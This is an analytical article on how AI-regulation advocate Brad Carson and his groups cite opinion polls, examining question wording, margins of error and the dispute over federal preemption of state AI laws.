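# Brad Carson's use of public opinion polls to argue for AI regulation

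## What does Brad Carson use polls to argue?

Brad Carson is an American lawyer and former Democratic congressman who campaigns for binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). He leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, and a sister organisation, Public First Action, which works to elect candidates who favour such rules. Since 2025 he has told politicians that voters in both parties want AI regulated, often citing opinion polls.

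Carson represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005 and lost a Senate race in 2004. He later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses, served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer, and held senior Pentagon posts under President Obama, including under secretary of the Army. He became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021 and left in May 2025 to work on AI policy full time.

Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, launched ARI in March 2024. Roll Call's profile *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (January 2026) reports that the group has received money from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. Two months later, in the Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* (2026), Carson listed Coefficient Giving, Omidyar and the Packard Foundation among ARI's biggest funders and said that it takes nothing from the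 tech sector. The host, journalist Chuck Todd, pointed out that the Packard money came from Hewlett-Packard. Carson then acknowledged that some individual donors work at AI companies, and narrowed his claim to say that ARI takes no corporate contributions.

Carson founded Public First Action in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group has ties to three super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One backs Republicans, one backs Democrats and one backs both. Public First Action does not legally have to name its donors, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) identifies the AI developer Anthropic as the only disclosed one. AI executives and investors fund an opposing super PAC network, Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. Carson is therefore an interested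 party when he reports on public opinion, since he also runs a campaign to act on it.

### The argument in Carson's own words

Carson has made his case piecemeal, in statements spread over more than a year. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Majorities in both parties want safety rules for AI.
2. Voters support state AI laws and oppose attempts in Congress to block them.
3. A politician can therefore back safeguards safely, and the industry's lobbying is out of step with the electorate.
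4. Congress will in time follow the voters.

In his May 2025 talk *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Carson makes his boldest claim about majorities. He told the audience that "every poll you see" has 70 to 90% of Americans sceptical about AI and wanting it heavily regulated, but he named no poll. The claim combines two opinions that a pollster would measure separately, since a person can distrust AI and doubt that Congress would regulate it well, or enjoy using it and still want strict rules. "Every" is also too strong, because Castro's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* reports a survey of more than 2,000 US adults who split closely on whether AI would improve or worsen their own lives and careers.

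At that point in the talk, Carson worried that Americans might refuse to spend perhaps a trillion dollars on the power grid, or to live near nuclear plants, for a technology they dislike. He was not arguing for regulation. When he and Stewart launched Public First later in the year, the polls had become part of the case for rules. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes Carson's launch statement, which cites "overwhelming voter support for guardrails" and credits this to "polling" without naming a pollster.

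Carson has also drawn on what he sees at home to argue that the concern crosses party lines. He told the Chuck Toddcast about a "data center rebellion" in Oklahoma among religious, conservative Trump voters. This is an anecdote about local construction, which is a different issue from safety testing. His own organisation seems to think that Republicans still need persuading, since Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, describes its campaign to increase support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives.

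Carson turned to state laws in June 2025, when the Senate was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, a proposal campaigners and reporters called the moratorium. ARI joined other nonprofits in a petition against it, including the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which published the coalition's press release on 17 June. *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) quotes Carson as saying that voters "support the safeguards that state lawmakers are putting in place". He also listed safeguards the moratorium might remove, including transparency requirements and rules for young people online. His statement cites no survey, but the release later cites a poll by Common Sense Media and the firm Echelon Insights. Senators struck the moratorium from the bill two weeks after the release.

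By June 2026 Carson was appealing to politicians' self-interest. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* quotes him as saying that "the political risk is no longer championing AI safety" but ignoring what the public demands. He again named no poll. In the same release he promised that no elected official who backs safeguards would "stand alone", which suggests that backing them still carried some political risk.

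Part of the difficulty is salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. A senator can defy 80% of the electorate with little risk if few people base their vote on the issue, while a rival's advertising does immediate damage. Carson conceded to Todd in March 2026 that many people have concerns about AI but that it is "not the top of mind" when they vote, and said that his network spends some of its money on raising their awareness. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action wanted to make AI policy a standard campaign topic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the November midterms the group declared the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, though this is weak evidence because the group was judging its own success.

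To argue that the industry is out of step, Carson told Todd that hardly anyone wants to block state laws apart from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said his side polls a lot and that Democratic primary voters like AI companies even less than they like Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli politician. He gave no figures or question wording. The finding also covers only one party's most committed voters, and it concerns their feelings about companies rather than their support for any particular rule.

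Finally, Carson predicted that public concern would move Congress. He told Roll Call that voters' growing worries, especially over jobs and children's safety, would eventually create momentum in Congress, which he said "usually does the right thing". Two months later, he himself raised the best objection to this prediction when he discussed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media. It passed the Senate by a wide margin in 2024, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote that year. Carson blamed the money that companies such as Meta can offer party leaders, and concluded that sound and popular ideas can still lose.

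Carson hopes a presidential candidate will make AI a central issue in 2028. Once the argument reaches the early primary states, he said, "a few people can't control it anymore". His forecast therefore depends on AI becoming a more prominent issue than it was when he made it. Polls showing that people already favour rules cannot establish that this will happen.

### What preemption would do

The dispute over state laws is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As an example, Carson told Todd that when he went to renew his subscription to *The Washington Post* online, the price came with a small note that an algorithm had set it using data about him. New York law requires companies that set prices this way to display such a notice. The *Post* has many readers in New York, and Carson, in Oklahoma, saw the note too.

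If Congress barred the states from regulating automated pricing, New York could no longer enforce its rule, and the *Post* could drop the note for everybody unless Congress wrote its own notice requirement. Much of the dispute is about whether Congress would replace the state laws with a federal standard. Carson says Anthropic would prefer a comprehensive federal standard and wants states free to act until one exists. The moratorium would have suspended the state laws without replacing them with a federal standard.

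Carson compares this to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for much of what users post. He argues that Congress passed it before anyone understood what the internet would become, and that the companies then grew rich enough to stop Congress from changing it. This argument is about good lawmaking and doesn't depend on what the polls show.

### How a poll works

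Carson does not name a pollster or give a sample size or question wording in any of these statements, so anyone who wants to check his claims has to find and read the polls.

A poll estimates what a large population thinks from the answers of a small sample, and its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster finds those people. For the survey reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), Fox News's pollsters picked 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file. The petition against the moratorium gathered about sixty times as many names, but it is much weaker evidence of what Americans think because the signers chose themselves.

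Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If college graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Public First (2023) weighted a survey of 2,052 US adults by age and gender, race, education and state, using raking. In raking, the pollster adjusts the sample to match the population on one characteristic, then on the next, which slightly disturbs the first match, and repeats the process until the sample fits on all of them.

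That Public First is a British polling company, and its surveys are not Carson's. It was polling Americans about AI in March 2023, more than two years before he and Stewart started their group, so the shared name seems to be a coincidence. The two are easy to confuse because the Public First whose election poll appears in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* is Carson's group.

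The topline is the document to look for because it gives each question's exact wording and the overall percentages. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports an online poll that September in which 63% of adults agreed that AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, 17% disagreed and 20% were unsure. The question included examples, "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons" and blackmailing users, so respondents who had never thought about the matter had just read a list of reasons to say yes. A headline might leave out that wording and report only that nearly two thirds of Americans think AI could be dangerous.

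Toplines usually state a margin of error as well, the range within which chance in drawing the sample may move a result. For a sample of *n* people the standard formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an evenly divided public, where chance error is largest. The square root gives the typical size of a chance error, and multiplying by 1.96 widens the range to cover 95% of the samples a pollster might have drawn. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. Demand Progress lists 2.19 points for its 2,000 adults and 2.38 for the 1,700 registered voters among them, matching the formula.

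That exact match means the stated margins don't account for weighting, which normally adds some uncertainty. Smaller groups also have wider margins. If a poll of 1,000 includes 300 Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone is about 5.7 points, so claims about "both parties" are less certain than the headline figure. This hardly matters when majorities are 70 or 80%. Question wording matters more, and the formula doesn't account for it. The formula also doesn't apply to a sample that people chose to join, so the 0.4-point margin it gives for the petition's 60,000 signatures is meaningless.

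### Popular rules and wise ones

Even a flawless poll could show only that a rule is popular, not that it is wise, because that depends on what the rule would do and what it would cost.

The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress for regulating AI. This is better evidence than a simple yes-or-no answer, because it suggests that support survives at least one serious objection. The survey does not measure how much the five proposals would reduce innovation.

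Carson treats a policy's popularity as a sign that it is good because he trusts the public's judgment. He told Todd that a candidate who wants his support need only believe in having a democratic debate about AI, and that he has "confidence in the American people to come to the right conclusion". This trust is partly justified, since voters are the proper judges of which risks they are willing to live with, and a legislature needs a good reason to ignore them. But they are not especially well placed to judge whether a given safety test works.

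For example, Carson told the Chuck Toddcast that the law should forbid the release of any AI model shown to be capable of developing a biological weapon, and large majorities might well agree. But in his May 2025 talk, he recalled asking his University of Virginia students why terrorists almost never use such weapons. His answer was that conventional attacks are far cheaper and easier, and he urged people who worry about AI to study when violent groups actually use the means available to them. How much a ban on release would improve safety depends partly on what such research finds.

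## What did ARI's own polls ask, and do other polls agree?

ARI has published results from at least four rounds of polling since October 2024, and hired the commercial firm Morning Consult for all of them. It released each set of results during a political dispute, as is normal for an advocacy group, and the questions were usually about that dispute. Industry groups do this too. When Congress and the states were fighting over who should make AI rules, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reported that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy. Most of ARI's questions concern fakes, chatbots, surveillance or weapons. Only its May 2026 poll comes close to testing Carson's main claim, that voters in both parties want binding safety rules, and Morning Consult interviewed only Republicans for that poll.

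### The polls up to March 2026

Morning Consult interviewed 2,001 registered voters between 16 and 19 October 2024. MacKenzie's *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They’ve Been Exposed to AI Misinformation* reports that 55% believed they had come across AI-generated fake information during the presidential election. In the release, ARI also pointed out that 31 states had no law on AI in political content. Carson commented that such misinformation was "everywhere", but the poll can't show that, because it would miss fakes that fooled voters and count genuine photographs they wrongly suspected.

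From 13 to 15 February 2025 the firm interviewed 2,076 registered voters, and ARI released the answers in several announcements. The one on national security, MacKenzie's *Poll*, reports that 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. An ARI official used the announcement to ask Congress for more protection against biological and chemical risks. In March ARI released the answers on government decisions, while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was reportedly considering AI for its cost-cutting. The Hill's *Majority of voters don’t want government to make decisions using AI* reports that 55% opposed letting the government use AI to decide who qualifies for benefits such as unemployment assistance, tuition aid and food aid. Gastfriend told the newspaper that people were worried partly because they didn't know what AI was. Nearly a fifth of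 the sample had never heard of ChatGPT, so some of these opinions may not have been very firm.

Voters reacted more strongly to the chatbot questions in the same interviews. In the topline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 82% would bar children under 16 from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships, and 86% would hold a company accountable if its chatbot encouraged someone to do harm and the harm followed. Morning Consult then asked whether voters worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots or that it would go too far. The question was fair because it presented both worries equally, and 58% chose not far enough while 24% chose too far. The 58% is probably a little high, because the preceding questions had dealt with erotic chatbots, children and self-harm. Three months later, Carson told his audience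 that every poll found 70 to 90%, which is well above this result.

ARI's next poll came during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had barred the model in response. Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for the poll from 6 to 8 March 2026. Carson had already taken a side by joining former defence and intelligence officials in a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision. Rocco's *New Poll* (2026), ARI's press release, announced in its headline that three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

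The headline is accurate about weapons but wrong about surveillance. The March topline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), shows that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 73% thought military policy should require a human operator's approval. On surveillance, the press release's 76% is the share who were *concerned* that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance. When Morning Consult asked directly about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, 57% supported them and about a quarter opposed them. Support for limits was weaker still in the dispute itself. When asked what the government should do about a company that refuses such uses, 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 28% chose either compelling the company or banning it from business, and 31% were unsure.

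Some of the March answers also contradict each other. Only 11% disagreed that lethal decisions should involve human judgment, yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide alone to take a life. Those who disagreed with the first statement or were unsure about it made up only 25% of respondents, so at least a few people agreed with both statements. Survey researchers call this tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented acquiescence. It inflates support in agree-or-disagree questions, which ARI uses often.

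ARI's weapons result can be checked against a poll that Morning Consult ran on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that has argued against precautionary AI rules. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% of 1,976 adults, including 81% in each party, wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. On surveillance, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, close to ARI's 57%. Morning Consult ran both polls, so they could share a flaw in the sample, but ARI did not get these answers by slanting its questions.

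### Ten questions for Republicans

Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026 for what appears to be ARI's most recent poll. The Hill reported the results on 14 May in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), when the White House was considering an executive order on the oversight of AI models. ARI had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. The poll gave a Republican administration a reason to accept the recommendation.

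The table takes its figures from the May topline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and combines strong and moderate answers. Where the figures total less than 100%, the remaining respondents were unsure, apart from rounding differences.

| | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals exploit advanced AI | 83% concerned, 15% not |
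| 2 | A plan President Trump is considering to test AI for security risks before release | 76% support, 12% oppose |
| 3 | Trump's remark on Fox News that advanced AI needs some safeguards | 89% agree, 5% disagree |
| 4 | A choice between quotations from two officials, David Sacks and Scott Bessent | Bessent 71%, Sacks 12% |
| 5 | Preferred approach to testing | Required by law 71%, voluntary 17%, none 12% |
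| 6 | Big Tech companies should not police themselves | 82% agree, 11% disagree |
| 7 | Safety review like that for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither | 50%, 41%, 9% |
| 8 | Compulsory independent audits | 85% support, 7% oppose |
| 9 | Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China | 77% support, 9% oppose |
| 10 | Government power to delay an AI system that experts judge a serious threat | 81% yes, 8% no |

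Question 5 matters most for Carson's argument because it offers three distinct policies and makes clear which of them involves a law. Respondents preferred independent testing "required by law for the most advanced AI systems" to voluntary testing by 54 points. Chance in drawing the sample can't explain a gap of that size. For two answers to the same question, with shares *a* and *b*, the margin of error on the gap between them is

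margin = 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*)

For shares of 71% and 17% in a sample of 750 people, the margin of error on the gap is 5.5 points. Weighting would widen it somewhat. If weighting raised the variance by two thirds, as it did in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey discussed below, the margin would be about 7 points and the gap would still be at least 47 points. Any serious doubt about the finding must therefore concern the questions or the people who agree to answer Morning Consult's surveys.

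Question 5 has no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to choose a policy anyway. This may have enlarged the majority for legally required testing, but it is unlikely to have created it. The highest share of unsure answers in the poll was 17%, on question 4. Even if the same share were unsure about testing and all of them chose legally required testing, the remaining supporters would still make up 54% of respondents.

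The order of the questions is a bigger worry. Before question 5, respondents had read about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, a testing plan that Trump was considering, and Trump's own call for safeguards. Republicans with no view on AI testing had just learned which side their president seemed to be on. The Republicans in this sample may have been especially open to such a hint, because ARI counted only people who identify outright with the party, not independents who lean towards it.

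Party loyalty affects answers about AI when questions name politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, compared with 8% of Republicans. That was the narrowest party gap among the eight policy areas in the survey.

Still, Trump's name doesn't seem to account for most of the support in ARI's poll. Compulsory audits, which the pollster described without mentioning him, got more support than the testing plan that carried his name. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that also favours safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 72% of the Republicans among them supported mandatory safety testing before release, almost exactly ARI's figure.

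Other questions in the May poll are much weaker evidence. Question 4 asked people to choose between "We've got to let the private sector cook", from Sacks, and "We're going to make sure that things stay safe", from Bessent. The topline identified Sacks as a former White House AI czar and Bessent as the serving Treasury secretary. Bessent's remark was chosen by 71%, the same figure as for required testing. But neither remark is a policy, and someone who wants companies to test their own products voluntarily could also choose Bessent's, so the result is little evidence of support for a law.

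Question 7 offered Republicans three answers: a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out on medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". Only 9% picked "neither", though two questions earlier 29% of the same people had chosen voluntary testing or no testing at all. At least a fifth of the sample had therefore rejected compulsory testing and then accepted a compulsory review when there was no voluntary option. The 91% who chose one of the first two answers would overstate Republican support for strict government review, and ARI rightly left that figure out of its press release.

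ARI worded its question about China less carefully. It told respondents in Question 9 that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", and then listed the benefits, such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and stopping terrorists from using it to build biological weapons. The wording assumes that China would agree, which is the hardest part of any such negotiation. The 77% who said yes were approving of a diplomatic victory, but the press release described them as supporting "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China". That might involve American concessions, which nobody had mentioned to respondents.

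Question 10 is also somewhat leading, because it supposes that experts have already found a serious threat. None of the ten questions gives respondents a reason to say no, such as that testing might delay useful products, raise prices or help Chinese competitors. A Republican voter could care about any of these, and we can't tell from ARI's poll how many of the 71% would change their minds on hearing about them.

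### Support when a rule has a price

The University of Maryland's survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 is the best available evidence on this point. Researchers asked respondents about a proposal to make AI programs pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions about things like loans, jobs or medical coverage. Respondents read a briefing, then judged five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the sides and ending with an argument against. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text.

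The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included serious arguments against the proposal. One warned that testing would raise costs for businesses, which would pass them on to consumers, and that innovation would suffer. About 60% of respondents found this convincing, including 65% of Republicans. The most persuasive objection was that federal bureaucrats could slip their own political bias into the tests, which 73% of Republicans found convincing. After considering the arguments, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

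Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". A large majority, 70%, gave it more than 5, but at least 9% of the sample favoured the proposal while rating it no better than tolerable. The result is weak support for Carson's case mainly because the proposal covers AI in banking, hiring and health care, whereas he is mostly concerned with the most powerful general models. The University of Maryland researchers drew the sample from online panels that people opt into, and only 7.9% of those invited took part. People willing to spend 20 minutes reading about AI policy may be unusual, and most voters will never hear such an orderly debate.

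Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project had found similar support a year earlier. According to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 80% in that poll favored keeping safety rules even if development slowed, including 79% of Republicans.

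These tests are easier than they look, because many Americans would not see slower development as a drawback. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held this view and only 8% thought development was too slow. For the 64%, slowing AI down is another reason to support a rule. A harder question would name a loss that people mind, such as more expensive services or a Chinese lead in AI, although even those may not worry them much. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same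 of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

### How large is the majority?

Polls that ask about regulation in general, rather than a particular rule, find smaller majorities, especially among Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which is not an advocacy group, asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It used a probability panel, whose members are selected at random instead of signing themselves up. Respondents could endorse the status quo, an option that most of ARI's questions don't include.

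The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March said there was "too little" regulation of AI, while 8% said "too much". In June and July, 68% of a sample made up largely of the same people said "too little". The rise could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. Among Republicans, the share saying "too little" rose from 53% to 58%, and 31% in the summer said the amount of regulation was about right.

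Each wave included only about 510 Republicans, so the margin of error on their figures, allowing for weighting, is between 5 and 6 points. The spring result is therefore compatible with slightly less than half of Republicans wanting more regulation. The summer result is more secure. The figures for independents are even less reliable. The centre reported 72% for them in its first account of the spring survey but 61% in the later file, after changing whom it counted as independent.

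Vanderbilt University's poll found lower support and a different pattern. It surveyed 1,032 adults from 20 to 23 February 2026, overlapping with Annenberg's spring survey. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. Chance could easily produce the 5-point difference between the parties, but not the 21-point difference between Vanderbilt's Democrats and Annenberg's (77%). The most likely explanation is that the two universities asked different questions. Democrats can criticise a Republican administration by saying the government has done too little, but Vanderbilt asked only whether to regulate AI at all.

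AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. These party figures resemble Annenberg's, but AP-NORC's question was about speed rather than rules. Labow also reports that 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

Even pollsters who favour regulation find different levels of support depending on how they describe it. Over two days, the AI Policy Institute tried eight versions of a question about federal oversight on the same sample of voters. Every version got majority support, ranging from 59% for national-security testing by itself to 78% when the alternative was no regulation. Support was 65% when the alternative was voluntary review.

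Carson is right that majorities in both parties favour safety rules. Polls by different pollsters, using different methods, show this, and in the Maryland survey the majorities held up against five counterarguments. His claim that 70 to 90% want AI *heavily* regulated is much harder to defend. Republican support reaches those levels when a pollster describes a specific precaution, such as a test or an audit, but falls to between 53 and 61% when the question is about regulation in general. These answers are consistent, since a conservative may distrust regulators and still want somebody to check a dangerous product before it goes on sale. ARI's 71% is a reasonable estimate of Republican support for compulsory testing of the most advanced systems, but it would overstate their support for AI regulation in general by 10 points or more.

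## Do voters oppose blocking state AI laws?

In most polls that ask the question directly, more voters oppose blocking state AI laws than support it. TechNet, a technology industry association, has responded with polls in which about three quarters of voters prefer a single national AI policy. Both results can be right because the two sides asked different questions, even though they were fighting over the same bills.

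### The fight over preemption

The House passed the ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that its supporters in the Senate cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, as sponsors of the amendment.

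The Senate vote count makes the opposition look firmer than it was. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican senator behind the proposal, eventually joined the majority. It also quotes the founder of Common Sense Media saying that the moratorium had seemed to have a chance only hours earlier.

MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against the moratorium, and helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. Carson concluded that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter".

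In November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) publicised letters of protest, including one signed by 103 Republican state lawmakers, according to its *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025) reports that Scalise gave up the idea on 2 December. ARI's statement, MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, quotes Carson as saying that Americans want safeguards, "not a rules-free zone for Big Tech".

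President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes it as aimed at preempting state regulation. The order can't do this directly because only Congress can override state laws, so it has to rely on the president's other powers, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025).

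Proposals in 2026 to override state AI laws offered supporters of those laws something in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a framework from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government stop dangerous releases. By 4 December, however, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covered three major proposals, including a revised bill from Trahan, that would not override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

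### The polls ARI borrowed

ARI appears never to have commissioned a poll on preemption. In a May 2026 poll, less than a month before Obernolte and Trahan's draft became public, ARI asked Republicans ten questions, none of which mentioned state laws. ARI has instead used allied groups' polls in its campaigns against preemption.

The first came from Common Sense Media, which led 77 organisations against the moratorium, and the polling firm Echelon Insights. They surveyed 1,022 voters in May 2025. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The release paraphrases this question but quotes another, in which 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording is a campaign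 slogan, and it raised apparent opposition by 22 points. When ARI and its partners announced their petition in June, Common Sense Media's press release cited the 81% and left out the 59%.

Some of the 59% may have disliked the budget bill more than the moratorium. The polling firm YouGov avoided this problem in a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed preemption. On 18 June 2025 it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The question didn't mention the budget, children or China. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed (36% strongly), 18% were in favour and 27% were unsure.

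The Institute for Family Studies asked again in November, this time about a provision in a military spending bill. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% were opposed, 19% were in favour and 24% were unsure. It also says that "majorities across parties" reject blocking the states, but its own figures contradict this. Trump voters were opposed by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, so opponents were the largest group but not a majority. *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, by ARI's MacKenzie, repeats the mistake in the same words.

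Demand Progress, the progressive group whose poll on AI dangers appeared earlier, surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November. It told them that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing AI laws, and asked which of two statements came closer to their view. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% said they should not. Republicans split 47% to 41%, much closer than in the other polls. One reason may be that this question stated both positions plainly, whereas people asked whether they "support or oppose" a ban can simply reject it.

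These majorities are modest, and another YouGov survey suggests that they may not extend to the whole adult population. On 26 November YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults about the federal government blocking states "from passing their own laws regulating AI". The two most common of the five answers together made up half the sample, so strong and mild opposition combined can't have exceeded 50%. The Institute for Family Studies polled voters, who may follow such disputes more closely than other adults.

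### How TechNet's polls differ

Morning Consult, the firm ARI uses for its own polls, interviewed 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June 2025 for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). Respondents had to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". They could not answer "both" or "not sure", and 71% chose the national policy.

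The pollster then told them that state legislatures had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. It asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China, whether fifty changing sets of laws would burden small companies, and whether state officials knew enough to set security standards. In one question it mentioned the opposing argument, that federal regulation is too slow, but asked only how worried people were about startups. Morning Consult then repeated the original choice, and 76% picked the national policy "after learning more". TechNet put this second figure in the headline of its press release, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025).

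The information made little difference, since most people had chosen the national policy before they received it. When TechNet repeated the exercise with 1,978 voters in November, support rose from 71% to 75%. The forced choice matters more than the information. In June, 22% of respondents had no opinion on whether a single national standard was important for American influence abroad, but immediately afterward all respondents had to choose a side on the policy for the first time.

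The word "development" may also matter. Many of the state laws at risk govern how people and companies *use* AI, such as the bans on pornographic deepfakes and the rules for mental health chatbots that the Institute for Family Studies listed in its June report. A voter could sensibly want one national policy on building AI models and still want her state to punish someone who makes a deepfake of her daughter.

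Morning Consult itself got a very different result a month after TechNet's second poll, in a National Tracking Poll published in December 2025 by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies. Of 1,800 registered voters, 57% said that states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said that states should be prohibited from doing so and 18% were not sure. The question gave local needs as a reason to allow state laws and a "patchwork of regulations" as a reason to prohibit them. The introduction was less balanced, because it described Trump's order as one that "restricts states from enacting their own laws". That overstates what an executive order can do and may have turned Trump's opponents against prohibiting state laws. The preceding question was about a White House dinner for technology executives.

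| Poll | Choice offered | Background or reasons in the poll | "Not sure" offered? | What would replace state laws? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Support or oppose blocking state regulation for ten years | None in the question | Yes | Not mentioned | 55% oppose, 18% support |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 1,000 state bills, China, costs to small companies | No | A national policy, but no mention of voiding state laws | 76% national, 24% states |
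| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Allow state AI laws or not | A bill in Congress would prevent them | Yes | Not mentioned | 52% allow, 35% do not |
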